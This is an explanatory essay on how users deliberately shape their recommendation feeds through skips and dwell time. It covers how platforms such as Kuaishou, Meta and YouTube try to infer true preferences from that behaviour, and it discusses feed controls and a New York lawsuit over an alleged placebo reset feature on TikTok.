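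In the music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues, everyone heard random songs from the same pool, but engagement changed when listeners were promised recommendations. A company comparing the two versions as products would have preferred the one with the promise if it counted ratings and clicks, and the one without it if it counted listening time per song, though neither measure would have reflected the quality of the songs.

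A platform may also have little reason to look for the fault, because users who organise to correct its recommendations can raise its total engagement, as in the model by Fedorova and colleagues.

People may spend more time in an app because the feed has improved or because they are struggling to correct it. Reported satisfaction can help distinguish these explanations, since it should rise in the first case and fall in the second. In Kuaishou's live test, people spent slightly more time in the app and reported more satisfaction, which fits the first explanation better.

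A test that compares two groups of users on a single date could completely miss a decline in the variety of what they consume, even if nobody is acting strategically. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated shoppers and music listeners who chose some items from recommendations and others on their own, while the system periodically retrained on their choices. At the end of the simulations, people who relied more on recommendations could appear to consume a wider variety. But when the researchers held that reliance fixed and followed people over time, variety fell with every recommender they tried.

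### From likes to dwell time, and then what?

Dwell time is a more reliable signal than likes only until users learn that the system has switched to it. Cen and colleagues warn that users and platforms then keep adapting to each other, which erodes users' trust. Many people already swipe or linger deliberately to influence their recommendations. Li and colleagues call this "intentional implicit feedback", because the actions look like ordinary viewing in the records but users mean them as instructions.

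Keeping the signal secret would be difficult. TikTok tells the public that it uses viewing behaviour, and X has published the weight it gives each second of predicted dwell time. People also form their own theories about what platforms measure, even when they are told nothing, and someone who wrongly believes a platform measures dwell time will distort their viewing as much as someone who is right.

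This pattern is a case of Goodhart's law, under which a measure tends to become unreliable once people have a reason to influence it. Streaming fraudsters who play each song for just over 30 seconds are a typical example. Strategic viewers are a less typical one because they often make the measure less accurate while trying to get better recommendations.

Dwell time probably loses its value as a signal more slowly than likes do, because changing how long one watches takes more effort than a tap. In the music-player experiment, telling people which signal counted changed their ratings far more clearly than it changed their listening times.

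In the same experiment, people who heard that dwell time would count for more rated fewer songs, so a platform that announces a new signal may lose much of the data it was getting from the old one. If the new signal then deteriorates too, the platform could end up with less reliable information than it started with.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Computer scientists study a related problem called strategic classification. In the standard example, a bank uses a formula to decide who gets a loan, and applicants change whatever the formula measures in order to qualify. They want the loan whether or not they can repay it. Cen and colleagues point out that recommendation is closer to a later version of the theory, in which people adjust their behaviour to get the correct decision. Recommendation also differs from both versions because a loan application is a single event, whereas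 everything a viewer does can become training data for later recommendations.

Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, which covers any situation where using a prediction changes what it predicts. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it brings about produces the same model.

Stable predictions are easy to mistake for an accurate picture of what someone likes. In the first film example, the service concludes that the person is a horror fan who clicks on 80% of horror films. It recommends horror, they click at that rate, and they ignore the occasional random comedy. Retraining will confirm the conclusion every time, although the person likes half of the comedies. The chess fans who skipped comedy in Haupt and colleagues' model sustained the system's mistake in the same way. A platform that checks its predictions only against behaviour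 in its own feed will find them highly accurate and miss this kind of mistake.

### Two ways to read the same skip

Researchers who want machines to infer people's goals from their actions face the same difficulty. The usual approach assumes that people simply act on their goals. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a machine share a payoff that only the person knows, so the person has a reason to choose actions that teach the machine. Haupt and colleagues note that recommending to strategic users can be described in the same way, with users teaching the recommender system.

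*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two kinds of learner. A literal learner assumes that people are just doing what they want, while a pedagogic learner assumes that people are teaching a literal learner. In the cat example, the two learners draw different conclusions from the same skip.

Suppose there are three equally common kinds of people. Cat lovers want nothing but cats, variety seekers enjoy cat videos in moderation, and the rest dislike them. The app shows everyone one cat video, which is worth 1 to the first two groups if they watch it, and then chooses a feed. The feeds are worth these made-up amounts:

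| | All cats | A few cats | No cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat lovers | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Variety seekers | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| People who dislike cats | 0 | 4.5 | 5 |

If people react naturally, only those who dislike cats skip the cat video. A system that takes reactions literally therefore treats a skip as proof of dislike and removes cats from the feed. It shows only cats to everyone who watches the video, because cat lovers gain more from that than variety seekers lose.

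Variety seekers who understand this will skip the video, giving up 1 to get a feed worth 5 instead of 3. A pedagogic learner expects them to do so. It infers that someone who skips is equally likely to dislike cats or to want fewer of them, and includes a few cats in the feed. Averaging over all three groups gives:

| Average payoff | People react naturally | People teach |
|---|---|---|
| Literal learner | 6.67 | 7.00 |
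| Pedagogic learner | 6.50 | 7.17 |

The pedagogic learner does better when people are teaching and worse when they aren't. The two possible mistakes are not equally bad, since taking teachers literally gives 7.00 and looking for lessons in natural behaviour gives 6.50.

Milli and Dragan prove that the four combinations come in this order, allowing for ties, in every game where the two sides share a payoff. The pedagogic learner is the best response to teachers, so it does at least as well with them as the literal learner does. Teachers choose their behaviour to help a literal learner do better than it would with natural behaviour. The literal learner is the best response to people who act naturally. A literal learner with teachers therefore always does at least as well as a pedagogic learner with people who are not teaching.

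They also used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved across a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. In half of the conditions, participants were asked to teach. They knew that another person would learn from their route which colours were safe, and that they would earn a bonus based on that person's score. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal learner identified the safe colours slightly better than the pedagogic learner, though the difference was not significant. One reason is that people teach inconsistently. Only 70% of those asked to teach fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. In simulations, this much inconsistency reduced the pedagogic learner's accuracy to 90%, which explains only part of the result.

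A more accurate model of behaviour might not solve the problem. Milli and Dragan show that a model can be better at predicting what people do but worse at inferring what they want. Their counterexample can be adapted to videos. Suppose a person sees three videos they like, finishing two and skipping one, and six they dislike, skipping two and leaving four halfway through. Model A assumes exactly these rates. Model B differs only in wrongly assuming that people skip two-thirds of the videos they dislike and leave a third halfway through. Both models also wrongly assume that liked and disliked videos are equally common.

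Model A predicts the person's behaviour better, but it gives a 50% chance that the person disliked a skipped video. Model B gives 67%, which is correct because its two errors happen to cancel out. Companies usually judge models by how well they predict watching and skipping, and by that test they would choose model A.

This is a good argument for taking skips fairly literally when choosing what to show next, since strategic users already skip with that reading in mind. The argument is weaker when a platform's interests differ from its users', because the proof assumes a shared payoff. It also doesn't justify using the records for other purposes. A system that takes skips literally gives variety seekers a tolerable feed, but it wrongly records that they dislike cats, and a new algorithm trained on that record would repeat the mistake.

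### Is gaming small beside ordinary noise?

An engineer might reply that people skip videos they like for dozens of ordinary reasons, and that a few deliberate skips hardly matter. The calculation at the start of this section assumed that people deliberately skip half of the liked videos they would have watched, which is far more than anyone has shown. Smaller shares have much smaller effects:

| Share skipped on purpose | Chance that the person liked a skipped video |
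|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 50% | 43% |

The TikTok user from the earlier example deliberately skips three of 332 videos a day. If they liked all three, their case would be close to the second row. The engineer is right on average across everything the user watches.

However, people don't spread their deliberate skips evenly across topics. If those three skips were all of cat videos, and the person saw only five cat videos that day and liked them all, the system would record them as rejecting most of the videos on a subject they enjoy. In the TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues, skipping videos on a topic reduced how much of that topic an account received.

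More data reduces random noise but not the error caused by deliberate skipping. Suppose a person would naturally skip 20% of cat videos. The measured skip rate would have a standard error of 8 percentage points after 25 videos and less than 1 point after 2,500. If the person also deliberately skips half of the videos they would otherwise watch, the measured rate will approach 60% with more data, not 20%. That rate may then change when the platform changes its algorithm, which is when engineers need it to be stable.

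There is little direct evidence of how large the problem is. The surveys by Haupt and colleagues and by Fedorova and colleagues counted people who shape their feeds but didn't count skips. The music-player experiment counted skips, but the researchers couldn't tell which of the skipped songs people liked.

No published study seems to have measured deliberate and accidental errors in the same viewing records. Researchers could do this by asking people, after a random sample of skips, whether they liked the item and why they skipped it. They could then calculate how many skips of liked items were deliberate and check whether those were concentrated in particular topics. The questions would have to be rare, since people who expect them may start to skip differently.

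## How can a platform learn preferences from people who know they are being observed?

A platform can ask people what they prefer. Several platforms now train their recommender systems on survey answers as well as on watching and skipping, and live tests suggest that people prefer the resulting feeds. But surveys rarely show why someone skipped a video. Platforms can also try to correct for misleading behaviour, give people less reason to send false signals, or offer controls that work better than skipping.

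### Training on survey answers

Kuaishou sometimes asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" below a video, and users can answer with one tap. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the app uses the answers. The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and people respond less than 2% of the time, so Kuaishou gets at most one answer per 10,000 views. Someone who watched 332 videos a day, the average in Masood and colleagues' TikTok study, would answer about once a month.

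In ordinary training, the much larger volume of viewing data would outweigh these survey answers, so the Kuaishou team gives them a separate part of the network with its own parameters. The team then uses direct preference optimisation, a method from language-model training, to train the main model to rank satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones. This method normally compares the model with a fixed reference model, but Kuaishou's system learns continuously, so the team uses the survey part of the network as the reference. In live tests, this improved the app's measures of satisfaction.

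The survey question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. Under Kuaishou's three-second rule, a skipped video could trigger the question only if the video was less than six seconds long. The platform can therefore use the answers to identify boring videos that someone watched on purpose, but almost never good ones that they skipped on purpose.

Facebook similarly asks users in randomly chosen viewing sessions to rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a small model that learns to predict these ratings, partly from the main system's predictions of behaviour. Meta weights the ratings to correct for differences between people who respond and people who don't.

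Meta published the accuracy, precision and recall of this model and of its earlier rules for inferring interest. Together, these figures imply that about 39 of every 100 videos in the test were good matches:

| Per 100 videos | Earlier rules | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to be good matches | 37 | 41 |
| Correctly predicted to be good matches | 18 | 26 |
| Good matches missed | 21 | 13 |
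| Overall accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |

The earlier rules were slightly less accurate than predicting that no video would match, which would have been right 61% of the time. This is strong evidence that a platform can misjudge people's interests even with a great deal of behavioural data.

In a live test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Since ratings and engagement improved together, the extra engagement probably didn't come from people trying to correct a bad feed.

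A person's deliberate skips can still mislead this model, because it relies on predictions that the main system learned from behaviour. The survey answers help it learn what a skip usually indicates across many people, but not what one person meant by a particular skip, unless that person answers a survey about it.

Other platforms look for survey questions that predict whether people will come back. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) describes one such survey-based measure, which a social media platform added to the last stage of its ranking. In live tests, engagement and retention were higher, and users saw less low-quality content.

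### Many signals, one hidden preference

A platform can also combine survey answers with watching, skipping, likes and dislikes, and treat them all as imperfect measurements of the same thing. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) does this for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed.

Their model first makes a baseline prediction for each reaction. For this it uses only the video's length, the circumstances of the session and the user's general habits, such as how often they press "like". A second part of the model uses everything known about the person and the video to predict how far the reaction will differ from the baseline. For a yes-or-no reaction, the two parts add up to the log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p):

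log-odds of the reaction = baseline + advantage

Suppose the baseline gives a 50% chance that someone will finish a 10-second clip and a 10% chance that they will finish a 5-minute video. The full model gives 60% and 25%. In log-odds, the clip's advantage is 0.41 and the video's is 1.10, so the video looks like the better match even though the person is less likely to finish it. Comparing the two models is another way to correct for duration bias, and it also corrects for habits and circumstances.

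The baseline trains separately and stays fixed during the rest of training, so the second part of the model improves only by accounting for what the baseline misses.

In the model, the advantage for each reaction depends on three hidden numbers: how much of a video the person will consume, how likely they are to respond actively, and whether the response will be positive or negative. Predictions about finishing a video can use only the first number, while predictions about likes, dislikes and survey answers use the other two. Without this restriction, the model could mix the three numbers, and they would lose their separate meanings.

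The ranking score uses consumption and positivity but leaves out the tendency to respond, because someone who reacts to everything may be delighted or furious.

Chang and colleagues compared the new model with the one that YouTube was using:

| Prediction | Measure | Existing model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch time | Typical error (lower is better) | 24.47 | 23.35 |
| Finishing the video | PR-AUC (higher is better) | 0.690 | 0.672 |
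| Like | PR-AUC | 0.252 | 0.319 |
| Dislike | PR-AUC | 0.0038 | 0.0054 |

PR-AUC measures how well a model picks out the videos that get a certain reaction. Random guessing scores roughly the share of videos that get that reaction, so the figures for dislikes are low because dislikes are rare.

The gain for likes depended on combining the two parts. The baseline alone scored 0.186 and the advantage alone 0.072, but together they scored 0.319. Knowing how freely someone gives likes seems to make each like much more informative.

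In a 14-day live test, YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment rose by 2.67%, and the other measures the team monitored didn't get worse. The paper doesn't explain how YouTube measures enjoyment, so some of the improvement may be in the same kinds of behaviour the model predicts.

The method corrects for ordinary noise better than for deliberate signals. If someone skips half of everything, the baseline can account for this as a habit. But if they skip only cat videos, neither their general habits nor video length can explain it, so the model will infer that they don't value cat videos.

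The model also assumes that errors in different reactions are unrelated once the hidden numbers and the baseline are accounted for. A fan who finishes, likes and shares a dull video to promote its creator breaks this assumption. All three reactions are misleading for the same reason, but the model treats them as separate evidence of enjoyment.

Explicit negative feedback can supply some of the missing information. Chang and colleagues cite two industry papers from 2025, one on surveys that record bad experiences as well as satisfaction, and one on using explicit rejections in a large recommender system. *CoNRec* (2026) uses data from the Chinese shopping site Taobao to predict what people will reject over several days, which reduces the influence of the order in which the site showed them items.

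### Modelling the strategy itself

In principle, a platform could work out what each person is trying to achieve and interpret their behaviour accordingly. One of the systems in Haupt and colleagues' model does this, but it starts with information about how common each set of tastes is.

Cen and colleagues doubt that platforms could do this on a real social network. The platform would have to predict how each person would respond to any possible feed, but people have different goals, and many of the reasons for their behaviour leave no record. A person who skips a cat video may want more variety, or may have lent their phone to a friend. If the platform guesses wrong, it could do worse than if it had taken the skip literally, as in Milli and Dragan's comparison of literal and pedagogic learners.

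### Giving people less reason to signal

A platform can try to make false signals unnecessary instead of interpreting them. Haupt and colleagues propose three ways to do this and support all three with mathematical arguments, but they didn't test any of them on a platform.

One approach is to train the system as if a minority group were larger than it is, for example by adding copies of its members' records. Members of that group would then not need to exaggerate their viewing as much to be recognised. Suppose that 40 of 100 users are chess fans and 60 are football fans, and that 28 of the chess fans and 30 of the football fans leave the same ambiguous record. The system does best by recommending football to all 58. If it gives chess fans 10% more weight and reduces the weight of football fans to keep the total at 100, the ambiguous records count as 30.8 chess fans and 28 football fans, so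 it recommends chess instead.

This helps 28 people and harms 30. A platform might accept this if the minority is otherwise badly served, but Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that doing so can lower average welfare. The platform also has to know which records to copy, which is difficult if it can identify chess fans only from the behaviour it is trying to correct.

The second proposal is an "automatic incognito mode". The platform promises that watching or skipping mainstream content, such as comedy, won't affect later recommendations. Chess fans can then enjoy comedy without worrying that the platform will start recommending football.

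How well this works depends on how popular comedy is. The table uses the earlier example, in which 45% of users are chess fans. Without the promise, chess fans skip comedy so that the platform recognises them.

| Payoff per person | Chess fans, no promise | Chess fans, promise | Football fans, no promise | Football fans, promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone likes all comedy videos | 2.33 | 2.67 | 1.64 | 2.67 |
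| Everyone likes 45% of comedy videos | 2.33 | 1.05 | 1.27 | 2.48 |

In the first row, the promise is ideal. Everyone watches comedy honestly, so the system learns that it can safely recommend comedy when a user's tastes are unclear. In the second row, comedy is no longer a safe choice, and the system does better by recommending football to anyone who has watched neither chess nor football, including 72% of chess fans. The average payoff still rises from 1.75 to 1.84, but chess fans lose more than half of theirs.

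Haupt and colleagues note that chess fans may get worse recommendations under the promise, but argue that the promise can't lead to new equilibria because it only takes options away from the system. That isn't true in general. If an outcome is unstable only because the system would switch to another rule, banning that rule can make the outcome stable.

The third proposal is to change what people see during the cold start. Ideally, the platform would show videos that everyone enjoys and that reveal their tastes, but these aims often conflict. In the chess example, everyone enjoys comedy, so watching it reveals nothing about their tastes. Replacing the comedy with equal amounts of chess and football would raise the chance that a chess fan watches some chess from 28% to 39%. But the cold start's value to an honest viewer would fall from 0.67 to 0.50, because they would dislike half of the videos.

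### Algorithms that people don't need to manage

Cen and colleagues describe a more general aim, which they call a trustworthy algorithm. An algorithm is κ-trustworthy for a particular user if it meets two conditions in the long run:

payoff from acting strategically ≤ payoff from acting naturally

payoff from acting naturally ≥ κ

The first condition means that users gain nothing by planning their reactions. The second rules out algorithms that meet the first by being uniformly bad. For example, a feed containing only videos that everyone hates would meet the first condition, because users couldn't improve it by skipping strategically, but it wouldn't be trustworthy.

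The film service from the previous section fails the first condition, because one person could raise the share of recommendations they enjoyed from 65% to 80% by ignoring comedies. If the service let them choose between a horror feed and a mixed one, they could pick horror, enjoy 80% of the recommendations and still click honestly on any comedy they came across. For this person, the service would then be κ-trustworthy for any κ up to 0.8.

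Cen and colleagues recommend that platforms offer users a choice of algorithms and an easy way to give feedback. A choice of algorithms is especially useful when people want different things at different times, since they know their current mood and the platform has to infer it. Neither remedy has to remove every gain from strategic behaviour, as long as the remaining gain is too small to be worth the effort.

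The definition is a useful target, but it is hard to tell whether a platform has met it, because the platform can't directly observe users' payoffs. It also leaves out how much users trust the platform. Someone who wrongly believes they need to manage a trustworthy algorithm will still send it misleading signals.

### Letting people state what they want

Buttons for rejecting recommendations are now common. *CoNRec* lists Taobao, YouTube and TikTok among the services that have them. Facebook announced a "Not Interested" button for Reels, its short-video feed, in October 2025, according to Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025). In Kaplan and colleagues' audit, TikTok's button worked at least as well as skipping in every run.

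Other controls give people more precise ways to influence their feeds. Spotify has private sessions and lets listeners exclude playlists from their taste profile, the record it uses for recommendations. TikTok has sliders for broad topics, and Instagram began letting people type in topics for its video feed in late 2025. Each kind of control addresses a different problem:

| Control | What it can do that a skip can't | Main limitation |
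|---|---|---|
| Private session | Let someone watch a video without changing their feed | They have to turn it on beforehand |
| Exclusion from a taste profile | Undo the effect of something already watched or played | They have to notice what caused the problem |
| Feed reset | Remove the influence of an old interest all at once | It also discards what the system had got right |
| Topic slider | Ask for fewer cat videos without asking for none | The topics may be too broad |
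| Written instruction | Make a specific request, such as stand-up comedy without swearing | The system has to recognise which videos qualify |

A reset can also give users a reason to signal again. It begins a new cold start, when each reaction has the most influence, so a chess fan might be especially careful to avoid comedy just afterwards. Exclusion instead lets people watch naturally and correct the record later. It is the closest thing to the "unwatch" button that researchers auditing TikTok found missing in 2022.

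Controls often do less than their names suggest. According to Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023), "Show More" and "Show Less" change a video's ranking score only temporarily. That may suit a passing mood, but someone who wants to avoid a subject permanently will have to keep repeating the request. *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* (2023) notes that people who give negative feedback also tend to expect a quick response. If they don't see one, they may go back to skipping.

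Few people use explicit controls often enough for this feedback to replace behavioural data, as Kuaishou found with its "not interested" option. A private mode could have the same problem, because people who like the idea may forget to switch it on.

A control can still be useful even if people rarely use it. One accurate request to see fewer cat videos could replace dozens of deliberate skips, and the platform could keep learning the person's other preferences from their ordinary viewing.

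### Can people game the controls?

Platforms can't always take explicit feedback at face value, since people also press "like" on videos they don't enjoy, as one respondent to a survey by Haupt and colleagues did. Haupt and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they suggest that platforms can do so because giving this feedback doesn't require people to give up anything they enjoy.

An instruction such as "show me fewer of these" is different, because the person giving it isn't saying whether they enjoyed the video. Meta wrote in 2022 that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see less of the same kind. These actions contradict each other only if the platform treats both as ratings, since someone can enjoy a post and still have had enough of the subject.

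People will still exaggerate an instruction if the platform follows it only partly. Suppose someone wants 10% of their feed to be about cats, but the platform infers from their viewing that they want 15%. If it sets the share to the average of its estimate and their slider setting, they can get 10% by setting the slider to 5%. If the platform's estimate is 30%, even a setting of zero leaves them with 15%. If the platform uses only the slider setting, they can set it to 10% and get 10%, whatever the estimate.

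Controls are easier to abuse when they affect other people's feeds. If enough "Not Interested" taps reduce a post's overall reach, a group can organise to suppress it. A platform could apply each tap only to that user's feed, but it would then lose an early warning about posts that many people dislike.

Random surveys are harder for groups to exploit. Kuaishou shows the question on 0.5% of views, so a fan who wanted to praise a creator's work would have to watch about 200 videos to see it once. But random selection doesn't stop an individual from answering strategically. Someone who enjoyed a cat video but wanted more variety might say they were dissatisfied with it, particularly if they knew the answer would affect their recommendations.

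### Should platforms reveal which signals they use?

Secrecy can protect a platform against fraud. Keeping the checks for fake listeners secret makes royalty fraud harder and costs ordinary listeners little.

Secrecy is less useful against people managing their own feeds, because they will act on folk theories instead. Cen and colleagues warn that it can also make these people trust the platform less. Some remedies also work only if users know about them. If a platform stopped using comedy to judge people's tastes but didn't tell them, chess fans who skip comedy to keep it out of their recommendations would have no reason to stop.

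Disclosure can also distort behaviour, as it did in the music-player experiment. Publishing weights, as X has done, helps outsiders scrutinise the system but also shows users which behaviours to manage. Most users would probably benefit more from knowing what each control does, how long its effect lasts and which activity doesn't affect recommendations. A platform could publish this and still keep its fraud checks private.

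### The New York lawsuit against TikTok

People also need to believe that the controls work. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, alleges that TikTok gave some users, including teenagers and children, controls that did nothing.

James sued TikTok in 2024, accusing the company of misleading the public about how well its safety tools worked, including "Refresh" and "Restricted Mode" (City & State, 2024). A state judge in Manhattan later let the case proceed, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Must Face NY Suit Over Teens' Mental Health*.

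The allegations about non-working controls became public on 7 October 2026, when the court unsealed an updated complaint. Jones (2026) reports in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* that they concern "Algo Refresh", a tool for resetting a person's recommendations. According to the lawsuit, TikTok ran repeated tests in 2023 on thousands of people who had chosen to use the tool. Some got the working version, while others were led to believe that they had reset their feeds when nothing had changed. TikTok allegedly compared how long the two groups stayed on the service and how advertising revenue changed.

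The lawsuit quotes an internal chat in which a product manager objected that the feature "is about algorithm transparency and control" and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that". The suit also alleges that the working version had only a temporary effect, although TikTok had told people it would reset their recommendations.

TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations in court. It said in a statement that, like most companies, it regularly tests new products and features to understand how they work in the real world. The court has not decided whether the allegations are true.

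Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) describes a separate test, begun in 2021, in which TikTok allegedly withheld a new safety feature from 10% of its US users. TikTok confirmed in a filing that some of its tests leave part of its traffic with "the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for those users. Withholding a new feature is a common way to measure its effect. The alleged refresh test raises a different problem, because the people in it had asked for a change and believed they had received it.

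A placebo group gives a cleaner measure of what the reset does, because people who reset their feeds probably differ from people who don't, and everyone in the comparison has pressed the button. But TikTok could have offered the button to a random half of its users and compared everyone in that half with everyone in the other. This would have needed more people, since many would never press the button, but nobody would have received a false confirmation.

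A false reset could also make the data misleading. Someone who thinks they have a fresh feed may watch and skip with unusual care to train it, while the system adds this behaviour to their old record. If unwanted videos keep appearing, the user may conclude that they watched the wrong things or that the controls are useless.

The cat example shows how much confidence a control needs. Watching the cat video is worth 1, and each later place in the feed is worth 0.5 with the usual mix or 0.3 if cats take over. The person can skip the video, or watch it and then press a button that is supposed to prevent the extra cats. If r is the probability they give to the button working, watching is the better choice when

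1 + 0.3n + 0.2n × r > 0.5n

or r > 1 − 5/n, where n is the number of later videos at stake. If n is 10, they need to think the button is more likely than not to work. If n is 50, they need to be more than 90% sure.

People who care most about their future feed therefore need the most convincing that the feedback buttons work, and a news report about placebo controls could be enough to send them back to skipping. They can't easily test a button themselves, because their feed changes from day to day anyway. An independent audit could check using matched test accounts, provided that the platform treats those accounts like real users.
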